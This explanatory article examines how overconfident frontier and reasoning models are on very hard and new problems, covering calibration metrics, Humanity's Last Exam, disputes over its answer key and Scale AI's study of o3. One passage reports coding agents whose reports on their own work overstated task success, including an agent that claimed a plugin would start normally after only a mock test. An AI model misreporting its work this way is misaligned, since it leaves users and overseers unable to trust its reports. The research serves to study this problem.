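# Overconfidence of frontier and reasoning models on new and very hard problems

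## What overconfidence is and how it is measured

A language model is overconfident when it states more confidence in its answers than their accuracy supports. For example, in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested the December 2024 version of OpenAI's o1 on very hard questions written by specialists, taken from *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). They asked the model to give a confidence between 0% and 100% with each answer. Its confidence averaged 93%, but only 8% of its answers were right.

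The probability that a model writes down for its own answer being correct is its stated confidence. The term implies nothing about an inner feeling of certainty: the model produces the number as it produces the rest of its text, because the prompt asks for one. Over a set of answers, overconfidence then has a simple measure:

confidence gap = mean stated confidence − accuracy

On these questions, o1's gap is 85 percentage points. A positive gap means overconfidence and a negative one means underconfidence. The gap depends on both the model and the set of questions. On GSM8K, a set of simple mathematical word problems, o1 stated an average confidence of 100% and got 96.4% right, a gap of under four points. Its average confidence was 7 points higher on GSM8K than on the harder questions, and its accuracy was 88 points higher.

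### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, stress that calibration is separate from accuracy. A model that gets only one in ten hard questions right can be perfectly calibrated if it states 10% confidence in each answer.

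Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers usually measure it with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

Suppose two models answer the same ten questions and each gets two right. Model A gives every answer 20% confidence. It is calibrated, with no gap between its mean confidence and its accuracy, but its confidence scores can't be used to find the two right answers. Model B gives its two right answers 95% confidence and its eight wrong ones 85%. Its discrimination is perfect because every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, but its mean confidence is 87% and its accuracy is 20%, a gap of 67 points. Someone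 who knew this pattern could still find B's right answers by discarding every answer below 90%.

A model can also be poorly calibrated when the gap between its mean confidence and its accuracy is zero. Suppose it answers ten questions and gets two right. If it gives 100% confidence to two wrong answers and 0% to the other eight, including both right ones, its mean confidence and accuracy are both 20%, but its confidence is as wrong as possible on four of the ten questions. Most studies therefore also report a calibration error, which summarises the distance between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers.

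Researchers disagree about whether to emphasize calibration or ranking. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense prefer calibration, because users need the confidence number itself to be meaningful. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, report only AUROC, because models often put their stated confidence on the wrong scale but the ranking may still be sound. Both choices are reasonable, but AUROC cannot detect overconfidence, because adding the same amount to every confidence number leaves AUROC unchanged.

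### How researchers obtain a confidence

The most common method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number after its answer. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, asked models for their best guess together with a percentage, and the test of o1 followed their set-up. The method works on almost any task and records what a user would read, but the results depend on the wording of the prompt. When Han and colleagues asked o3, a later OpenAI model, to explain its confidence as well as its answer, its mean stated confidence on GSM8K rose from 84% to 90%, even though it did not supply the explanations. Its accuracy stayed at about 97%.

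It is unclear how much a model's stated confidence depends on the particular answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five small open models on general question-answering sets. When the models gave their own answers, their stated confidence distinguished correct answers from wrong ones moderately well, with a mean AUROC of 0.70. When the researchers supplied the answer and the model wrote only the probability, that probability barely distinguished correct answers from plausible wrong ones. These models' stated confidence may reflect how difficult the question looks more than how good the answer is.

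Anyone with access to a model's output probabilities can measure its confidence without asking for it, by computing how probable the words of its answer were. This measure is less objective than it looks, because it also depends on the text before the answer. When Kim and Kang held each answer fixed and changed only that text, the mean probability rose from 0.15 to 0.73. Users also don't see these probabilities, only the generated text.

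Researchers can also ask a model how confident it is before it attempts a task. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, described 1,140 short Python tasks to a range of models, asked for the probability of success on each, and had the models attempt the tasks separately. These estimates show whether a model could turn down a task before spending effort on it. They cannot show whether the model would notice a mistake in finished work, and estimates made before and after the work can differ. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, describe a browser-settings task for which an agent that had only read the code gave a 45% chance of success, naming a specific risk. Another agent built on the same model gave 82% after seeing a patch that looked plausible but failed.

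Advance confidence is hard to measure in reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. Such a model can solve a short task in its hidden chain of thought before it writes its "advance" estimate. Barkan and colleagues prevented this by setting the reasoning budget to zero for short tasks, but few people would use a model that way for a hard problem. Long tasks make it possible to measure advance confidence with reasoning turned on. Kaddour and colleagues let the estimating agent read a software project's files but not change them or run any code, so it could reason as long as it liked without testing a solution.

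Researchers can measure a model's confidence without asking it to state a number, by putting the same question to it many times and counting how often it gives its most frequent answer. Wei and colleagues asked each question in SimpleQA, their set of short factual questions, 100 times. For o1-preview, an early reasoning model, the frequency of the top answer roughly matched its accuracy, but every model they tested stated confidence that was too high.

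Agreement between repeated answers has been a much worse sign of correctness on harder questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which GPT-4.1 answered graduate-level science questions 50 times each. In 77% of cases at least four-fifths of the answers agreed, and in 48% of those cases the majority answer was wrong. The runs came from a university course, and the exact model versions were not recorded. In Ding's own smaller rerun with a known version, GPT-4.1 was again more self-consistent than a smaller model from the same family but no more accurate.

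Agreement measures how concentrated a model's answers are, and wrong answers can be concentrated too. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested Qwen3, an open model that can run with or without a chain of thought on the same weights. In all ten comparisons, turning reasoning on made two wrong answers to the same problem more likely to match. For the larger of the two versions tested, the chance rose from about 10% to 19% on problems from the AIME mathematics competition. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports a similar result for agents, which were mostly wrong in 52 of the 61 cases where they behaved consistently on a hard task. That figure is partly a result of the study's definition, which classed a task as hard when the models mostly failed it.

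Agreement between samples is still useful. In mathematics, Del and colleagues found that two samples gave an AUROC of about 0.73 from stated confidence, 0.71 from agreement, and 0.84 from the two combined, so each carries information that the other lacks. But measuring agreement can take a lot of computation, and Han and colleagues call the amount needed for 100 repeats on hard reasoning questions prohibitive. It also requires answers that a program can match with one another, which is difficult for proofs because two proofs of the same theorem may have hardly a sentence in common.

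Models often present difficult work without a numerical confidence estimate, but a proof that ends without reservation, or code that an agent submits as finished, still implies that the work is correct. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) describes models that, in proofs for the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, checked a pattern on small cases and then asserted that it held in general. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) catalogues unfaithful claims in agents' reports on their own work, and 235 of them (69.3%) overstated task success. In one case, an agent rebuilt a plugin, ran an isolated start-up test against a mock client, and reported that the plugin should start normally, although the test did not use the real services.

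Implied confidence is the signal people act on, but it is also the crudest. It yields no percentage, so researchers can't compute a calibration error from it. They can count how often a model presents wrong work without hedging, and how often it abstains by declining to answer or reporting that it found no solution. Abstention rates vary greatly between models. On SimpleQA in 2024, GPT-4o left 1% of the questions unattempted and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet left 35%. A missing hedge also doesn't always reflect an estimate of success. *Proof or Bluff?* attributes some of the faults in models' proofs to training that rewards giving a final answer in a fixed format, a habit that suits numerical problems but not proofs.

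### New problems and hard problems

A model's training cutoff is the date its training data ends. A post-cutoff problem is one that first appeared after that date, or a question about an event whose outcome became known after it. Contamination is the presence of test problems or their answers in the training data. A model trained on the answer to a problem may reproduce it correctly and with high confidence, so on an old test it can look more accurate and better calibrated than it would on new questions.

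Novelty and difficulty are independent, although the problems people most want solved tend to have both. A teacher can write a new arithmetic exercise that nearly every current model will solve. The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and is widely discussed in training data, but it remains unproved. Difficulty also depends on the solver. A frontier-difficulty problem is one that the strongest models of its time mostly fail, though later models may solve it routinely.

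A test has to specify whether it varies difficulty or novelty. SimpleQA varies difficulty. It includes a question only if at least one of four model responses to it was wrong, but it also requires that the question be answerable as of the end of 2023, so that all models with training cutoffs up to that date can be evaluated equally. Its questions are obscure rather than new. *Blind Spots* (2026) also varies only difficulty, comparing an easier and a harder set of command-line tasks. Models lowered their advance estimates on the harder set, but by less than their success rates fell, and overconfidence grew by 2 to 3 points. To isolate novelty, a researcher would need equally difficult problems from before and after the training cutoff. Such problems are hard to find because difficulty is usually judged by whether models fail, and contamination changes how often they fail.

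Humanity's Last Exam shows how the newness and difficulty of questions can change. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a question reached human review only if several leading models had failed it or, for multiple-choice questions, had done no better than chance. This selection made the questions hard for those models, and the questions were also new to them. The questions have since been made public, so only a contamination check can show whether they are still new to a model with a later training cutoff.

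### Who depends on the estimate

People ask for help with hard questions because they cannot easily answer them themselves, which also makes the replies hard for them to check. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compares models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in those answers after reading standard explanations. People's calibration error was much larger, and on multiple-choice questions this was mainly because they overestimated the models' accuracy.

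Even experts can find proofs hard to check. In *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), which reports expert reviews of solutions to research problems in mathematics, one reviewer rated a correct proof "essentially flawless" but still found it "quite difficult to check line-by-line". Using another model to check proofs only partly solves the problem. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that an automatic grader built on o3 sometimes gave high marks to incomplete or invalid arguments because they were well structured and used the right vocabulary, though it marked solutions too low about as often as too high.

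An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, and no one may read its output until it finishes. Whether it continues, spends more effort, or passes the task to a stronger model can depend on its own estimate of success. Barkan and colleagues isolated this dependence with an artificial contract market. A model received nine offers, one at a time, to solve a programming task, and it could decline any of them. If it accepted, it gained $1 for solving the task and lost $1 for failing. The researchers chose tasks that the model had an even chance of solving, so accepting every offer would earn nothing on average.

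The models' decisions were consistent with maximising expected utility given the probabilities they stated, but those probabilities were too high, so the models took on too many tasks. GPT-4.1 barely lowered its estimates after repeated failures, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept only about half the offers and earned more, although it became no better at telling which tasks it could solve.

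## Expert-written questions: Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam, the source of the questions on which o1 was overconfident, is a set of 2,500 questions that specialists wrote to be too hard for the leading models of 2024. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, ran the project with Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers. They and the question writers described the test in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (*Nature*, January 2026). Almost every model tested showed large overconfidence, but part of the measured overconfidence is due to the test's official answers, many of which are disputed or wrong.

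### How the organisers built the test

Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries contributed questions. Most were professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author. Each question needed one short, unambiguous answer that a quick web search would not turn up. Mathematics makes up 41% of the final set, but the questions cover many subjects. One sample question is about how many paired tendons a small bone in hummingbirds supports.

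GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 screened the questions before human review, with o1-mini and o1-preview added for text-only questions. Questions with an exact answer, such as a number or a name, passed only if every model got them wrong. Multiple-choice questions passed only if no more than one model got them right, since a single right choice might be a lucky guess.

The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to human review. Reviewers with graduate degrees helped contributors refine their questions, which left about 6,000 candidates. The organisers and expert reviewers then approved the final selection. Scale AI announced 3,000 questions at launch, and later corrections reduced the public set to 2,500 in April 2025. About 24% of these are multiple choice, and 14% require the model to interpret an image.

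The organisers also keep a private set of questions. A model that did much better on the public questions than on the private ones would probably have been trained on the public ones. Scale Labs runs a public leaderboard for the test but does not report scores on the private set. Readers therefore cannot tell from the leaderboard whether models released after the questions became public were trained on them.

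### How the test collects and grades confidence

The prompt requires an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%, in that order. It does not mention a penalty for wrong answers or an option to decline. A model that doesn't know the answer is expected to guess and give a low confidence. Each multiple-choice question has at least five options, so a calibrated model guessing at random would give a confidence of 20% or less. On a question with an exact answer, its confidence would usually be close to 0%.

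A second model, OpenAI's o3-mini, grades the responses. It extracts the final answer from each response, decides whether that answer matches the official one, and copies the stated confidence. It is instructed not to solve the problem or argue for a different answer. This keeps its own mistakes in mathematics or chemistry out of the grading, but if the official answer is wrong, it marks a correct answer wrong.

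The judge records a confidence of 100% when a response contains no confidence number. If a model omitted the number from 5% of its answers, and would otherwise have written 60% in those cases, this rule would raise its mean confidence by two points. If a model replied only that it did not know, the judge's instructions would lead it to record a wrong answer with 100% confidence, so the most cautious reply possible would count as extreme overconfidence. Such replies may be rare because the prompt explicitly asks for a number, but anyone comparing models should check how often each one omits it.

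### Results for models of 2024 and 2025

These results are from the *Nature* paper. The calibration errors are root-mean-square (RMS) values. Each is the square root of the average squared difference between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers sorted by stated confidence.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | RMS calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7 | 89 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1 | 84 |
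| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6 | 88 |
| o1 | 8.0 | 83 |
| DeepSeek R1 (text-only questions) | 8.5 | 73 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 7.8 | 75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6 | 72 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3 | 50 |

The last three models came out after the organisers had published the questions. The table covers 2024 and 2025, and the top entry on Scale Labs' leaderboard has since reached 54.8% accuracy.

The organisers also used the first four models in the table to filter the questions, so these models' low accuracy is partly a result of that selection. Their accuracy is above zero mainly because models don't answer the same way each time, and a model may later get a question right that it failed during filtering. The organisers warn that small differences close to zero are not strong evidence of progress.

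Models with similar accuracy can have different calibration errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 differ by less than 4 points in accuracy but by 22 points in calibration error. Claude 4 Sonnet is about as accurate as o1, but its calibration error is 8 points lower. These models must have distributed their confidence differently, although the table does not show how.

The *Nature* paper concludes that models often give wrong answers with high confidence and fail to recognise when a question exceeds their capabilities. In an earlier version, Phan and colleagues reported calibration errors above 70% "across all models", but they changed this to "most models" in the published version. GPT-5, at 50%, is the exception in the published table. Scale Labs calls the combination of high calibration error and low accuracy strong evidence that the models confabulate, or invent answers.

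The table is strong evidence that the models' stated confidence was much too high. It is weaker evidence that the models could not tell which questions were beyond them, because a badly calibrated model can still reliably give higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones. It is even weaker evidence of confabulation, because it does not distinguish invented answers from those that are wrong for other reasons, such as a mistake in a long calculation.

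The *Nature* paper also compares the accuracy of six reasoning models with the length of their output. Accuracy rose with length up to about 16,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write, and then fell. A very long chain of thought was therefore no reason for extra confidence in the answer. This doesn't necessarily mean that thinking for longer made the models worse, because they may have written their longest outputs for the hardest questions.

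### Errors in the answer key

If the official answer to a question is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, and its justified confidence counts as overconfidence. Suppose 10% of a test's official answers are wrong, and a model answers every question correctly with 100% confidence. The model is perfectly calibrated, but the judge would give it 90% accuracy and so an apparent confidence gap of 10 points. Its RMS calibration error would also be 10 points, because all its answers fall in the same confidence group.

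The effect is smaller for weaker models. Setting aside cases where a model happens to give the same wrong answer as the key:

added confidence gap = share of wrong keys × model's true accuracy on those questions

If 10% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that actually gets half of the affected questions right appears 5 percentage points more overconfident than it is, while a model that gets one in twenty right appears only half a point more overconfident. Errors in the key therefore inflate measured overconfidence more as models improve.

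The organisers' selection method made wrong answer keys more common. When a question's key is wrong, any model that gives the right answer is marked wrong, so the question passes the filter even if it is easy. Suppose 3% of the 70,000 attempts, or 2,100, involved a wrong key and no model matched any of those keys. If each attempt was a separate question, about 16% of the 13,000 questions sent to human review would have had wrong keys, more than five times the original share.

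Many questions were so specialised that the organisers did not expect reviewers to verify each solution in full, only to check that the question followed the guidelines. To find remaining errors, the organisers paid people to report them after the release and checked each report themselves, consulting the question's author where needed. They also removed questions that were easy to answer by searching the web. To find candidates, they looked for questions that a model answered correctly with search tools and wrongly without them, then examined each by hand. According to the *Nature* paper, the models performed similarly before and after these questions were removed.

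To estimate how many errors remained, the organisers recruited students from leading American universities to solve samples of the questions in full. The students, the organisers and the questions' authors discussed each suspected error until they agreed. A first sample of 200 questions revealed several common problems, such as open-ended questions and answers that depended on rounded numbers. The organisers removed or revised questions with similar problems and audited another 200. Their final estimate of the "expert disagreement rate" for the public set was 15.4%. With a sample of 200, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way.

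Disputed answer keys cannot explain most of the earlier models' overconfidence. If every disputed question had a wrong key and o1 had answered all of them correctly, its accuracy would rise from 8% to about 23%. Han and colleagues measured its average confidence at 93%, so the gap between its confidence and accuracy would still be about 70 points.

### The dispute over chemistry and biology

FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI tools for scientific research, found a much higher error rate in chemistry and biology. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes its audit of the 321 text-only questions in those subjects, which used independent experts and an AI agent that searches the scientific literature. Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly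 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* puts the share of wrong or misleading answers at about 29% and reports that the test's original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that it had vetted.

The organisers responded with their own review in biology, chemistry and health, and found a disagreement rate of about 18%. They attribute much of the difference to the number of experts who check each question. When they counted a question as disputed if just one expert dissented, their figure rose to 25%. In several cases one reviewer knew of an important source, such as a paper several decades old, that the others had missed. They also argue that some answers come from a contributor's laboratory experience and are hard to confirm in published work. Some multiple-choice questions, they add, ask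 for the most plausible of the listed options, which may differ from the best answer to an open question.

The point about multiple experts is convincing, because a single reviewer can easily miss something in a narrow field. The point about laboratory experience is less helpful for measuring calibration, because if other experts can't verify an answer, a model's disagreement with it is weak evidence of overconfidence. Even by the organisers' lower figure, about one in six of these questions is in dispute, so researchers should be cautious about comparing models' calibration in these subjects. The audits don't show how common errors are in mathematics, the largest subject on the test.

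### Corrected versions

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) re-examined all 2,500 questions. Most of the team work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. Experts judged each question, answer and worked solution. Several leading models also attempted each question eight times, to show where their answers differed from the official one. For questions that seemed repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections, models suggested others, and a final group of experts chose among them.

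The team accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many revisions changed only the worked solution, which the grading does not use, so 1,143 is not a count of wrong answer keys. The uncertain questions may also be sound. Many are in physics, engineering or the humanities, where the team often could not settle whether the official answer was right.

One clear error was in a question about a patient with a complete palsy of the oculomotor nerve, which controls most eye movements. The official answer was that the damage was in the reticular formation, a diffuse network in the brainstem, but the corrected answer is the midbrain, where the nerve originates. Before the correction, a model that confidently answered "midbrain" would have counted as overconfident.

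Another correction, to a question about speculative decoding, is more debatable. In this method, one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question was what share of the draft would be accepted if both were the same model. The original answer was slightly less than 1, because the two stages use different computations on the graphics processor and can produce slightly different numbers. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, the theoretical value. The original answer can be correct on real hardware, so the right answer depends on whether the question is about the algorithm or its implementation.

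They then tested seven models on the text-only questions, before and after the corrections:

| Model | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Calibration error before (%) | Calibration error after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40 | 48 | 56 | 49 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33 | 43 | 45 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30 | 39 | 55 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39 | 47 | 40 | 32 |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 29 | 73 | 63 |
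| DeepSeek V3.2 | 25 | 36 | 56 | 46 |
| Qwen3 Max | 30 | 38 | 66 | 57 |

Calibration error fell by 7 to 10 points, or between an eighth and a fifth of its original value, because more of the models' answers now counted as correct. Their average confidence over the full set hardly changed. The drop was much larger on the questions whose wording or official answer had changed, where GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63% to 28%.

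Models' confidence was about 2 to 11 points lower on questions with faulty wording than on the repaired versions. A wrong answer key could not lower their confidence in the same way, because the key does not appear in the prompt.

These results may overstate the effect of wrong keys, because models helped to find and repair the errors. Experts made the final decisions, but a repair process that uses models' answers as evidence could still favour answers that models tend to give. All seven models were more accurate on the repaired questions than on the corrected set as a whole, Grok 4.1 by 14 points. This could be a sign of such a bias, or it could be because wrong keys let easy questions through the original filter. A team that repaired the questions without seeing any model's answers could help to settle this. The results may also understate the effect, because some of the 689 uncertain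 questions could have wrong keys that nobody has corrected.

Even so, calibration errors on the corrected set range from 32% to 63%. Wrong answer keys would have to be far more common than any of these audits suggests to explain the remaining error.

The organisers have their own corrected version, HLE-Rolling, which they update as people report problems and contribute new questions. They intend it for use once models approach the highest score the original answer key allows. Scale Labs reports that the Center for AI Safety released the latest version on 17 September 2026, after a year of internal checks and feedback from outside experts. The release also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from the private set.

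These changes make calibration errors on HLE-Rolling hard to compare with those on the original test, because a model's error could change even if the way it states its confidence does not. Correcting the answer keys should reduce apparent overconfidence, while replacing easy questions with harder ones will probably increase it. To distinguish the two effects, researchers would need to report results for the corrected original questions and the replacement questions separately.

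## What a calibration error means when almost every answer is wrong

The leading models of 2024 got more than 90% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam wrong. When accuracy is this low, calibration error mostly measures how high the model's stated confidence is. A large error shows that this confidence is far too high, but it gives almost no information about whether the model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. A model can also reduce its error just by stating lower confidence.

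### The formulas

To compute a calibration error, a researcher sorts a model's answers by stated confidence and divides them into groups, called bins. In each bin, the researcher compares the mean confidence with the share of answers that are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average difference, weighted by the size of the bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |conf_b − acc_b|

N is the total number of answers and n_b is the number in bin b. The mean confidence and the accuracy in that bin are conf_b and acc_b. The RMS calibration error, which Humanity's Last Exam uses, squares each difference before averaging and takes the square root at the end:

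RMS error = √( Σ (n_b / N) × (conf_b − acc_b)² )

Squaring gives more weight to large differences, so the RMS error is never smaller than the ECE for the same bins. The ECE is never smaller than the size of the confidence gap, because overconfident and underconfident bins can cancel out in the gap but not in an average of absolute differences. This gives a quick check on published figures:

RMS error ≥ ECE ≥ |mean stated confidence − accuracy|

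*Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) tested models on examination questions for specialist doctors, and one of its results passes the check. A model called Laya gave its chosen answers a mean probability of 71.6% and got 9.6% right, a gap of 62 points. Its ECE was 64.6%. The extra 2.6 points imply that Laya was right more often than its probabilities suggested in at least one bin.

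The measured calibration error depends partly on whether researchers use bins of equal width, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, or bins that each hold the same number of answers. In *PixMix*, Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021) used the second method, called adaptive binning, to compute RMS errors for image classifiers. Their baseline classifier labelled about 76% of ordinary test photographs correctly and had an RMS error of 5.6%. Humanity's Last Exam therefore adopted a metric from a setting where most answers were right.

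Chance also adds a little to any calibration error. If a bin holds 100 answers and the true accuracy is 50%, the observed accuracy will typically be off by about 5 points, so even a perfectly calibrated model would have an error of about that size. At 3% accuracy, the same effect adds less than 2 points.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence c in each answer and the outcome z, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

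Brier score = (1 / N) × Σ (c − z)²

A perfect score is 0. Always stating 50% gives 0.25, and stating 100% for answers that are all wrong gives 1. If answers in the same bin share the same confidence, the score splits exactly into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = Σ (n_b / N) × (conf_b − acc_b)²

resolution = Σ (n_b / N) × (acc_b − a)²

uncertainty = a × (1 − a)

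Here a is the model's overall accuracy. Reliability is the square of the RMS calibration error, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between bins, so it is zero if the model is right equally often at every level of confidence. Uncertainty depends only on a, and resolution can never exceed uncertainty.

Someone who knew only the model's overall accuracy could use it as the confidence for every answer. This constant forecast has no reliability error and no resolution, so its Brier score equals the uncertainty term. By this measure, the model's own confidence scores are useful only if their Brier score is lower than the constant forecast's.

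With ties counted as half, the formula for AUROC is:

AUROC = P(right answer has higher confidence than wrong answer) + ½ × P(the two are equal)

*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) sets out the equivalent definition that gives AUROC its name. For each possible confidence threshold, a researcher computes the share of right answers with confidence at or above it (the true positive rate) and the share of wrong answers with confidence at or above it (the false positive rate). AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate.

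### What happens as accuracy approaches zero

Suppose two models each get 3% of their answers right. One always states 90% confidence and the other always states 40%, so their calibration errors are 87 and 37 points. Despite this large difference, neither model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, because each model gives every answer the same number. The table adds two more models with the same accuracy. Calibration error is computed here with one bin for each distinct confidence value.

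| Stated confidence | ECE (%) | RMS error (%) | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 90% | 87 | 87 | 0.786 | 0.5 |
| Always 40% | 37 | 37 | 0.166 | 0.5 |
| Always 3% | 0 | 0 | 0.029 | 0.5 |
| 90% if right, 80% if wrong | 78 | 79 | 0.621 | 1 |

The last model has perfect discrimination, yet its calibration error is more than twice that of the model whose confidence is always 40%, and its Brier score is almost four times as high.

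Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, give the general formula for a model that always states the same confidence q:

ECE = |a − q|

An overconfident model's calibration error falls by one point for each point it gains in accuracy or drops in confidence. When almost every answer is wrong, models differ by only a few points in accuracy but can differ by tens of points in confidence, so most of the difference in their calibration errors comes from confidence. If every answer is wrong, the expected calibration error (ECE) equals the mean stated confidence.

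The leaderboard for the test by Phan and colleagues lists 22 models with accuracy below 10%. Their accuracies range from 2.7% to 8.6%, and their calibration errors from 69% to 89%. Most of that 20-point range must come from differences in how confident the models said they were, so the lower errors don't show that those models are better at recognising their own mistakes.

Differences in accuracy affect calibration comparisons more at higher accuracies. Yang and colleagues compared pairs of models on ordinary question sets and found that the more accurate model usually looked better calibrated. The correlation between the difference in accuracy and the difference in ECE was −0.67. They propose comparing models only after matching their accuracy. One method uses only questions that both models got right or both got wrong, which kept a median of 78% of the questions in their tests. Another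 reweights one model's right and wrong answers until its weighted accuracy equals the other model's. The model that looked better calibrated before matching often looked worse afterward.

### Too few right answers to measure discrimination

AUROC avoids the problem with the scale of confidence, but it requires enough right answers to compare with the wrong ones. GPT-4o got 2.7% of 2,500 questions right, so its AUROC is based on comparing 68 right answers with 2,432 wrong ones. With so few right answers, the 95% interval around an AUROC of 0.5 runs from about 0.43 to 0.57.

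Some of GPT-4o's 68 right answers were probably lucky guesses. About 600 of the questions are multiple choice. Random guessing would get about 120 right if each had five options, or 60 if each had ten, so it could in principle account for all 68. There is no reason for confidence to be higher on a lucky guess than on a wrong answer, so lucky guesses pull the measured AUROC towards 0.5. For example, suppose half of a model's right answers are guesses, with the same spread of confidence as its wrong answers. If its confidence separates the other half from the wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.9, the measured AUROC will be 0.7.

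Errors in the answer key add to the problem. If the 15.4% dispute rate for official answers also applied to the questions GPT-4o got right, about ten of its 68 correct answers would depend on a disputed key.

The Brier score does not help much either, because on such a test it is almost entirely another measure of how high the stated confidence was. At 2.7% accuracy, the uncertainty term is 0.027 × 0.973, or about 0.026, and resolution cannot exceed this. GPT-4o's RMS calibration error of 89% corresponds to a reliability term of about 0.79. Even if its confidence had separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly, the gain in resolution would have lowered its Brier score by only 0.026, about a thirtieth of the reliability term.

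Low accuracy also makes a given level of discrimination less useful. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that AUROC values for factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. In its simulation, a model with an AUROC of 0.71 was wrong 25% of the time. Withholding enough low-confidence answers to reduce the error rate to 5% also discarded 52% of the correct answers.

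At GPT-4o's accuracy, the same AUROC would be far less useful. Suppose the confidence scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold that kept half of the right answers, 34 of them, would also keep about 530 wrong ones. Of the answers kept, 94% would be wrong, even though the confidence scores carried real information.

### Scale AI's study of o3 and o4-mini

In April 2025, Han and colleagues at Scale AI noticed that OpenAI's new models, o3 and o4-mini, had much lower calibration errors on Humanity's Last Exam than earlier models. They investigated whether the new models were really better calibrated. They also calculated the error each model would have if a random number between 0 and 100 replaced its confidence in each answer. The table gives their results, with the confidence gap added.

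| Model | Accuracy (%) | Mean confidence (%) | Gap (points) | RMS error (%) | RMS error with random confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0 | 93 | 85.0 | 83 | 45 |
| o3-mini (text-only questions) | 13.4 | 96 | 82.6 | 80 | 42 |
| o4-mini | 18.1 | 77 | 58.9 | 57 | 39 |
| o3 | 20.3 | 55 | 34.7 | 34 | 36 |

The gap between confidence and accuracy shrank by about 50 points between o1 and o3. Lower confidence accounts for 38 of those points and higher accuracy for the other 12. Because most of the improvement came from lower confidence, it matters whether o3 lowered its confidence on the questions it was more likely to get wrong.

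Han and colleagues saw no strong relationship between o3's confidence and its accuracy. When they divided its answers into ten confidence bins of equal width and plotted the accuracy in each, the calibration curve was nearly flat. While o1 stated high confidence on most questions, o3's confidence was spread almost evenly from 0% to 100%. Its calibration error was only 2 points lower than random confidence scores would have produced, a difference the researchers did not consider significant. The other three models did much worse than random. The researchers point out that on a test where most models score low, stating lower confidence is enough to reduce the calibration error.

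The random baseline shows that a lower error doesn't have to come from better self-knowledge, but it is a weak standard. At o3's accuracy, a model that stated 30% confidence in every answer would have an error of about 10 points, well below the baseline's, even though its confidence would give no information about which answers were right. A model that stated 80% for every wrong answer and 90% for every right one would discriminate perfectly but could have a higher error than the baseline. Doing worse than the baseline is therefore evidence of poor calibration, but not of poor discrimination.

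The flat curve is more direct evidence that o3's confidence poorly distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. If o3's answers were spread evenly over the ten bins, each bin would hold about 250, and the 95% margin of error on each bin's accuracy would be about 5 percentage points either way. That could hide a modest rise in accuracy with confidence.

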